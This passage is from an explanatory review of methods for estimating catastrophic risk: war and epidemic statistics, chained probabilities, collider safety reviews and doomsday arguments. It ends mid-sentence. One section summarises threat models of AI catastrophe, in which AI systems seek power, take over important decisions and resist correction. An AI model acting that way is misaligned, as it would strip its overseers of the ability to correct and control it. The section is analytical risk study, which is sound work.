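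Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared each year's deaths in a conflict with the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. Large wars grew because the fighting escalated. They were not unusually long, and most did not begin with intense fighting. In each further year of a war, there was about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll would double and about a 1% risk that it would grow tenfold or more.

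Civil wars tended to shrink once they passed about 500 deaths a year, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states. If there is none, a future war could be far deadlier than the Second World War. This evidence is thin, because the yearly data include only 22 conflicts in this category. Even for civil wars, where the data are much better, the model's forecasts are very wide. Most of its simulations of a future civil war in the United States, China, India or Nigeria ended with between 1,000 and a million battle deaths.

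### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few epidemics were enormous. The tail was so heavy that the fitted curve, taken literally, had an infinite average. Since a disease cannot kill more people than there are, Cirillo and Taleb adjusted the curve to end at the world's population, and estimated a true average of about 7 million. They concluded that pandemics pose a potentially existential risk.

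Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) and found that a log-normal curve fit them at least as well as a power law. The statistics that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as evidence of a power law looked the same in data he simulated from the log-normal curve. The table shows what each of his fitted curves implies for an epidemic that has already killed 1,000 people.

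| Death toll | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 138 million (about that of the Black Death) | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 770 million (10% of the world's population in 2020) | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 7.7 billion (everyone) | 0.9% | 0.04% |

The curves differ by a factor of less than three for the largest epidemic on record, and by a factor of 23 for one that kills everyone. More data might eventually show which fits better, but the historical record is poor. Corral notes that the list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, presumably because nobody recorded the others.

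Neither curve gives a realistic probability of extinction, because neither includes any biology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list several reasons to expect that a disease would not kill everyone. To do so, it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outpace medical countermeasures. A curve based on past death tolls would reflect these obstacles only if earlier epidemics had been large enough to encounter them.

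### Near misses

A short record may contain no examples of a rare disaster. An event with a yearly probability of 0.4%, for example, has about a 67% chance of not happening in a given century. If it doesn't happen, anyone who simply counted cases would conclude that it never does. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, to address this problem by also analysing near misses.

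An analyst can estimate annual risk from near misses by estimating how likely each one was to end in disaster, adding up those probabilities, and dividing by the number of years. Suppose an 80-year record contains no disasters but ten near misses, each with a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a disaster. The expected number of disasters over the period is 0.5, or about 0.6% a year.

This method draws on evidence that a simple count ignores, but someone has to decide how close each near miss came to disaster. If the chance was really 1 in 200, the yearly rate falls to 0.06%. People can easily disagree by that much. When an officer catches a false alarm in time, one person may see a lucky escape and another may see proof that the safeguards work.

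### Multiplying steps

If a catastrophe requires a series of events A, B and C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for longer chains. The result depends heavily on the individual probabilities. Six steps with a 50% chance each give 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Six steps with an 80% chance each give 26%. Most people would find it hard to say whether an unprecedented event has a 50% or an 80% chance, but if they are wrong in the same direction six times, the answer changes by a factor of 17.

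Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for cryptography, used this method for nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only one route, a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He estimated that incidents that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year and that one in three grows into a full crisis. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that such use leads to full-scale nuclear war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5%. If that rate stayed constant for 300 years, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war would be between 6% and 78%.

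Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". He also estimated the chance of nuclear war, not of extinction, which would require at least one more step.

Estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents differ much more. Some virologists make influenza viruses more transmissible to study them, and critics worry that an infected worker could start a pandemic. The risk per year is the chance that a worker becomes infected multiplied by the chance that the infection leads to a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a rate of about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years and a 5% to 60% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. This gave a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory operates. Ron Fouchier, who did some of the research, estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical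 analysis of such work, notes that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

Both sides used the same formula and started from the same kind of data, but they chose different probabilities. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of high-security laboratories in general, while Fouchier argued that the special precautions in his own research made an accident far less likely. This is again Knight's problem of choosing a class of similar cases. The general record may overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory, but no single laboratory has operated long enough to demonstrate a risk as low as the one Fouchier estimated.

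Precautions can seem to reduce a risk enormously if their failures are assumed to be independent. Seven precautions that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in ten million. But if a single cause, such as a worker who ignores the rules, disables all of them one time in 1,000, they cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1,000, however many there are.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on modified bird flu viruses in 2017. If 14 laboratories operated for 300 years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would imply a 34% to 98% chance of at least one pandemic, while Fouchier's figure would imply a chance of about 1 in 8 million.

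### Multi-step arguments about AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an influential example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power (65%).
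2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using (40%).
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

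The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of just the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% would bring the product to about 12%, so a change of that size doesn't require a new argument.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. They write *p*₁ for the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives within a chosen period, and *p*₂ for the chance that it then takes over important decisions. The chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start is *p*₃. If they don't conflict at first, *p*₄ is the chance that they later come to, and that the AI resists correction. The probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

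*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The formula adds two routes to catastrophe, one for goals that are wrong from the start and one for goals that go wrong later. Growiec and Prettner illustrate it with several sets of inputs, including these:

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | not needed | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
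| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Growiec and Prettner say that nobody had asked experts for the four probabilities, so they chose values to match overall estimates that well-known people had already given. Their results are therefore not independent evidence about the danger, but the exercise is still useful for locating disagreements. Two people can agree that the total risk is about 20% even if one puts *p*₁ and *p*₂ at 50% each and the other puts them at 100% and 30%. They expect different things to happen, however, and might support different policies.

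### Linked steps and missing routes

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. One unlikely success does not prove a 2% estimate wrong, but titotal identifies a probable mistake in the method. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance of surviving the later ones should rise.

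As a made-up example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is fragile, in which case each of six steps towards a catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, the world is robust and each step has a 10% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 1.6%. The correct probability is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the chance of the second step rises to 82% once the first has occurred. But it is hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened and judge what would be likely there. People who keep judging from the world they know will underestimate the risk.

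A chain also covers only the routes its author includes. Hellman left out nuclear wars that start without a Cuban-style crisis. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse of AI, and their formula sets the risk to zero if AI never takes over. If other routes exist, the total risk is higher than the calculated risk, even if every probability in the calculation is correct. But the result can be too high if the author overlooks ways people might interrupt the chain.

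Engineers use fault trees to keep track of several routes to a disaster. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. If the disaster requires two independent failures, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either failure alone is enough, the analyst subtracts the chance that neither occurs from one. For instance, suppose a false alarm has a 10% chance of occurring in a decade, and a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war if it does. The chance of war by this route is 0.1%. If deliberate escalation has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a war in the same decade, the total chance is 1 − (0.999 × 0.995), or about 0.6%.

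But an international crisis would make leaders more likely both to believe a false alarm and to escalate deliberately. A Bayesian network can represent this by including "crisis" as a factor that affects both routes. The network is a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it influences, and each factor has a table giving the probability of its outcomes for every combination of influences. When new evidence of a crisis arrives, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities throughout the network.

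The network can handle linked steps, but it needs many more numbers. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no factors, those factors can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination needs its own probability of the outcome. An engineer studying a common type of valve may be able to measure many of these probabilities, but someone studying the collapse of civilisation has to guess most of them. The network also leaves out any factor that nobody thought of.

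Building such a model can be worthwhile even if the final estimate is poor. In a summary of his work for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), Seth Baum says that decision-makers often care less about the estimate than about what they can learn from the analysis, such as which safeguard would interrupt the most routes to catastrophe.

### What error bars leave out

Many of these estimates come with a range, but it usually covers only the uncertainty within the model. Clauset and Woodard report a margin of 0.1 either way on their exponent for terrorist attacks. Seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, this changes the probability by a factor of five in each direction. Using the earlier exponent instead of theirs changes it 600-fold, and a different type of curve could change it even more. They chose not to average their three curves into one estimate, partly because averaging can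 hide uncertainty about the shape of the tail.

Ranges for multi-step models can be misleading in the same way. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate spans a factor of ten, but even its low end is about three million times Fouchier's figure.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also used a chain to estimate extinction risk from research on dangerous pathogens. From a published risk assessment, they calculated a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gave a yearly risk of between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million. The top of this range is 50 times the bottom, entirely because of the uncertainty in the chance of a pandemic. They gave no range for the 1 in 10,000, which they call "somewhat arbitrary", although it is the number they know least about. If it could plausibly be as high as 1 in 100 or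 as low as 1 in a million, the top of the full range would be 500,000 times the bottom.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. More data on laboratory accidents would narrow the 50-fold range, because that part of the uncertainty is statistical. Such data would reveal little about how often a pandemic leads to extinction or whether the model includes the right steps. The ranges also leave out the chance that the argument contains a mistake, which matters most when the calculated risk is very small.

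## Safety studies of physics experiments, and errors in the calculation itself

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether it could destroy the world. They did the same before two particle colliders began running, around 2000 and in 2008. One of these calculations puts the risk below 2 × 10^−36. The chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than that.

### The first atomic bomb

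In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that a fission bomb might start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, 2024). If nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and released enough heat to make their neighbours fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and never believed in the danger.

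Teller then worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A reaction can spread through air only if the hot region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They calculated that losses to radiation would exceed the gains at any temperature. In their 1946 report, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they added that reaching the relevant temperatures would take much larger bombs than any then under consideration.

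The report came a year after the test, but Konopinski had already demonstrated that the atmosphere would not ignite. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, describes Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets beforehand on whether the explosion would destroy the world.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no numerical probability. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The first number appeared in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

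The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the scientists' analysis that would produce such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up and said it was "far, far too large". The figure is therefore no use as an estimate of the risk, though it may indicate how much risk Compton was willing to accept in wartime.

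### The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it was due to start, a letter to *Scientific American* suggested that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He mentioned that the collisions might produce "strangelets", but said that a strangelet disaster was not plausible either. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that his reply, which was meant to calm fears about black holes, started a new fear about strangelets.

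Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could grow by attracting and absorbing nuclei, and might eventually consume the Earth. A positively charged one would be harmless because it would repel nuclei.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues dismissed black holes because gravity between the colliding particles would be at least 10^22 times weaker than the nuclear force. For vacuum collapse, they relied on a count of natural collisions. Cosmic rays, which are fast-moving particles from space, have collided at comparable energies about 10^47 times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. None of these collisions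 triggered a collapse. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the risk is at most roughly

(2 × 10^11) ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

Strangelets were harder to rule out. Jaffe and colleagues argued that a disaster required four unlikely things to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous, they have a negative charge, and a collider can make them. A strangelet is fragile and much colder than the fireball in a collision, so one would be very unlikely to form there. Using assumptions that they believed would overstate the risk, they calculated a chance of about 2 × 10^−35 that RHIC would ever produce a typical dangerous strangelet.

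Jaffe and colleagues also looked for a limit that depended less on theory. The Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere, and iron nuclei from space have struck that iron about 10^28 times. If these collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and would probably break up before it stopped, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest. They allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million. The limit depended on which collisions they counted as similar to those at RHIC.

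| Lunar collisions counted as similar | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar nuclei with iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold or similar nuclei with iron, at RHIC's energy | No limit |

Jaffe and colleagues thought iron collisions at lower energies were a fair comparison, because theory suggested that strangelets would be easier to make at those energies. But someone who trusted the theory less could reasonably ask for a closer match to RHIC's collisions, and the Moon's survival would then provide a much weaker limit on the risk, or none.

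Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any strangelets these collisions produced could be slow enough to survive. They would drift into clouds of gas that later formed stars, and would destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated a risk of less than 2 × 10^−9 for each year that RHIC ran, or 2 × 10^−8 over ten years.

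This limit also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before a star could form would be harmless in space but potentially dangerous in a laboratory. Jaffe and colleagues considered this scenario contrived, but conceded that no wholly empirical limit covered every worst case. They based their conclusion that RHIC was safe on the theoretical arguments.

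### Kent's criticism of the collider limits

Kent argued that the empirical limits on the risk from RHIC were too weak to be reassuring on their own, contrary to what several of the physicists had suggested. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. With a world population of six billion, a 2 × 10^−8 chance of killing everyone means an expected 120 deaths, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. Nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and Kent argued that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad.

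The true risk may be lower than the upper limit, and Kent stressed that it could be zero. But someone who relies only on the limit has to be willing to accept a risk that high.

Dar and colleagues claimed that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 × 10^−9 a year, the expected number of disasters in that time is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. In the first version of their review, Jaffe's group described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

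In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how this mistake might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^−10,000, which seems to leave an enormous margin. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^−1, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

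After Kent's criticism, Jaffe's group removed the reassuring descriptions and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

Kent also tried to work out what limit would be low enough. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Treating deaths in a global catastrophe the same way gives a maximum risk of about 10^−15 a year. Counting the future generations who would never live could lower it to 10^−22, though he acknowledged this step was controversial. Some people involved in collider policy discussed a much looser standard, under which an experiment was acceptable if its risk of causing extinction was lower than the risk from asteroids,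 about 10^−9 a year. Kent replied that one danger does not justify adding another that people could easily avoid.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a new safety review before it started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) began by comparing LHC collisions with those caused by cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with energies at least equivalent to those of LHC collisions have struck the Earth since it formed, about 100,000 times the number of collisions planned for the whole LHC programme. Across the visible universe, cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 10^31 LHC programmes.

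As with strangelets, anything a cosmic ray produced would usually be moving much faster than its counterpart in a collider. A small, fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one could stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore gave several further arguments against a black-hole disaster:

1. Any microscopic black hole should disappear almost at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to lose energy. It should also be able to decay into the kinds of particles that formed it.
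2. If black holes were stable after all, most would carry an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun in their billions, with no visible effect.
3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, there are two possibilities, depending on the number of dimensions of space-time. They might grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. Otherwise they would grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense objects that astronomers observe to be old.

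Their argument about strangelets was stronger than the earlier one because RHIC had been running for several years. Jaffe's group had assumed that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei, and had assumed how fast any strangelets would move. RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei, and the same model predicted the mixture of particles from both copper and gold. The measured speeds also supported the assumption about strangelet speeds. These results made iron collisions on the Moon a better comparison, but physicists got them only by running the experiment whose safety was in dispute.

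Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat, but gave no overall probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the group, did speak of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference in Oxford.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Walter Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American* about black holes, calculated that RHIC did not have enough energy to make one, but added that his calculations "might be wrong" (*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, 2008). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how the possibility of a mistaken calculation affects the estimate of a very small risk.

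Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. A scientist who calculates a risk has calculated P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a study puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

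P(*X*) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The overall risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed, so refining the original estimate to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the overall risk. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would leave a risk of 1 in a million, because the proof could be wrong.

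The correction matters little for larger risks, since adding 1 in a million to a risk of 10% makes no practical difference. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake can also mean the true risk is lower than the published one. But if the published risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most 1 in a billion, while it could be higher by much more.

### How often scientific arguments fail

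Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often published arguments contain serious flaws. One study found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

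An argument can fail in its theory, in its model of the particular situation or in its arithmetic. Hospital studies found that staff got drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though mistakes could kill patients. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. A bug in a standard Java search program went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists.

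The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a failed model. Its designers were skilled physicists who knew the stakes were high. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the physics but had left out a lithium-7 reaction that turned out to provide most of the energy. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

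Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, based on how fast it was losing heat. He was wrong because his theory left out the heat that radioactive decay produces inside the Earth, which nobody yet knew about. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the calculation by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk the calculation was meant to rule out. The reasoning about RHIC had a gap, because it ignored survivorship bias until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

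These examples make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw believable, but they do not measure the error rate in physicists' safety studies. Biomedical papers and hospital prescriptions are different kinds of work, and Castle Bravo is famous because it went wrong. Many errors are also harmless. Kent's own paper overstated one of the collider limits by a factor of two, which made no difference to his argument. He corrected it only in 2015, after a reader asked about the figures. A safety argument with a margin of ten orders of magnitude could still hold after an error as large as the one at Castle Bravo, but one with a margin of only a factor of two might not.

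### The chance of disaster if there is a flaw

The most uncertain number in the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Retractions and error rates provide no evidence about it. The table keeps the published risk at 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, and varies only P(*X* | not *A*).

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
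|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |

The overall risk can therefore be 100,000 times the published figure or almost identical to it, so the formula does not show that every risk estimated to be small is actually large.

Ord and colleagues used it to work out what someone would have to believe to accept the LHC. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of catastrophe could be no higher than about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

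There is some reason to expect a number well below 0.15%, because a mistake in a safety argument does not make the danger real. For RHIC to destroy the Earth, strangelets would still have to exist, be stable, have a negative charge and form in the collisions. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that gaps in the lunar and supernova limits would not make strangelets any easier to produce. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also acknowledged that the gaps he had found did not affect the theoretical arguments.

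Wilczek relied on theoretical assumptions to dismiss the idea that colliders of the time could make black holes. Physicists later lost confidence in this argument because, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes, advances in string theory undermined those assumptions. But a black hole would be dangerous only if it also survived and grew, and there were separate reasons to think it would not.

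None of this gives a precise value for P(*X* | not *A*). If physicists are wrong about something basic, they may also be wrong about which dangers are plausible. This probability depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe seemed before anyone made the safety argument, so it is essentially a prior, with little evidence to correct it.

Ord and colleagues argue that the same reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because people have at least described ways it could cause a disaster.

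They also allow for errors in their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the published figure of 1 in a billion is correct. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is 1 in a million still raises the average risk to about 1 in 10 million. How much this matters depends partly on how often people run such experiments. With one experiment a year and a true risk of 1 in a million each time, the total risk over 300 years would be about 0.03%.

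### When independent arguments help

A second safety argument reduces the risk from a flaw in the first if it can still be sound when the first is flawed. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, possible flaws add only 1 in a billion to the risk.

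But safety arguments, like laboratory precautions, can fail together. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a single mistake invalidates both arguments would raise the added risk to about 1 in 10 million. Kent saw this problem in the case for RHIC. The theoretical arguments and the limits from the Moon and supernovae seemed to support each other, but the limits also relied on theory about how strangelets form and move. If that theory was badly wrong, both could fail.

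The arguments about black holes at the LHC complement each other better. Hawking radiation and the process by which a black hole would lose its electric charge depend on very similar physics. If Hawking radiation does not happen, black holes probably keep their charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth. The mistake that would defeat the argument from Hawking radiation therefore strengthens the argument from cosmic rays. The argument from dense stars covers the remaining case, in which black holes are both stable and neutral, although it too relies on models of how black holes would form and grow.

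Repeating a calculation independently can catch arithmetic slips, but a second team that uses the same model will repeat any mistake in the model, as would have happened at Castle Bravo. Ord and colleagues therefore also recommend testing a model's predictions about smaller and more common events. They further suggest that one group try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses the risk as objectively as it can, and that the groups then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates. For the collider reviews, much of the criticism came from outsiders after the physicists had published their reassurances.

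## Arguments from humanity's place in history

Doomsday arguments are a way to estimate humanity's lifespan without studying asteroids, weapons or any other particular danger. They are based on the assumption that people alive today have no special place in human history, and so are unlikely to be among the very first or very last humans. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed one version in the 1980s, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published another in 1993.

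Beard and colleagues found that people had used these arguments to support very different conclusions, from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it doesn't survive the next century.

### Gott's rule

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He knew little about East-West relations, so he assumed his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life. That gave him a 50% chance of seeing it during the middle half. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years after his visit.

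For a 95% prediction, he used the middle 95% of a lifetime. At the start of that stretch, 2.5% of the lifetime has passed and 97.5% remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end it is 1/39 as long. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which gives

200,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 5,100 years and 200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years

By this argument, there is a 95% chance that our species has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left, and a 2.5% chance that it has less than 5,100. More generally, the chance that something will last at least *Y* times its present age again is 1/(1 + *Y*). For the next 300 years, *Y* is 0.0015, so the risk of extinction is about 0.15%.

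This is close to the limits on natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long humanity has survived, but the two results do not confirm each other, because both rest on the same 200,000 years of survival. Gott also meant his figure to cover all human-made dangers, including nuclear war.

He tested the rule on 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within their predicted ranges. The test was undemanding because the top of each range was about 1,500 times the bottom.

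Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's rule is almost uninformative. If you come across something at a random moment and don't know its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. But once you know its age, your forecast should depend on what you already know about how long such things last. Gott's rule doesn't use that knowledge, so it gives a 60-year-old a 50% chance of living to 120.

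In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six oldest. Caves would bet that the dog would not live to twice its current age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

Caves also found that the rule holds only if the prior probability of a total lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*², the only prior that builds no time scale into the forecast. Dogs have an obvious time scale, but if nobody can identify one for humanity, Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best available guess.

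Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, thinks we know too much about humanity for Gott's prior to be reasonable. In his view, the danger comes from having the technology to destroy ourselves without good safeguards, and how many millennia people took to develop that technology hardly matters. Gott's prior declines smoothly, whereas Olum expects humanity either to fail fairly soon or to colonise the galaxy and last a very long time.

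Olum also looked at why Gott's rule had worked well for plays. Among Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, the frequency of long runs fell roughly as 1/*T*^1.7, which happens to be close to the prior Gott needed. The rule did worse for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but only 78% of such shows did.

### Birth rank

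Carter and Leslie's version counts people instead of years. It assumes that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption.

In Olum's example, about 60 billion people have lived so far, and there are only two possibilities. Either humanity dies out fairly soon, after a total of 200 billion people, or it lasts much longer and the total is 200 trillion. If you are a random human, your chance of having any particular birth rank, such as 60 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the total is small. By Bayes' theorem, someone who initially gave the small total a probability of 5% should now give it

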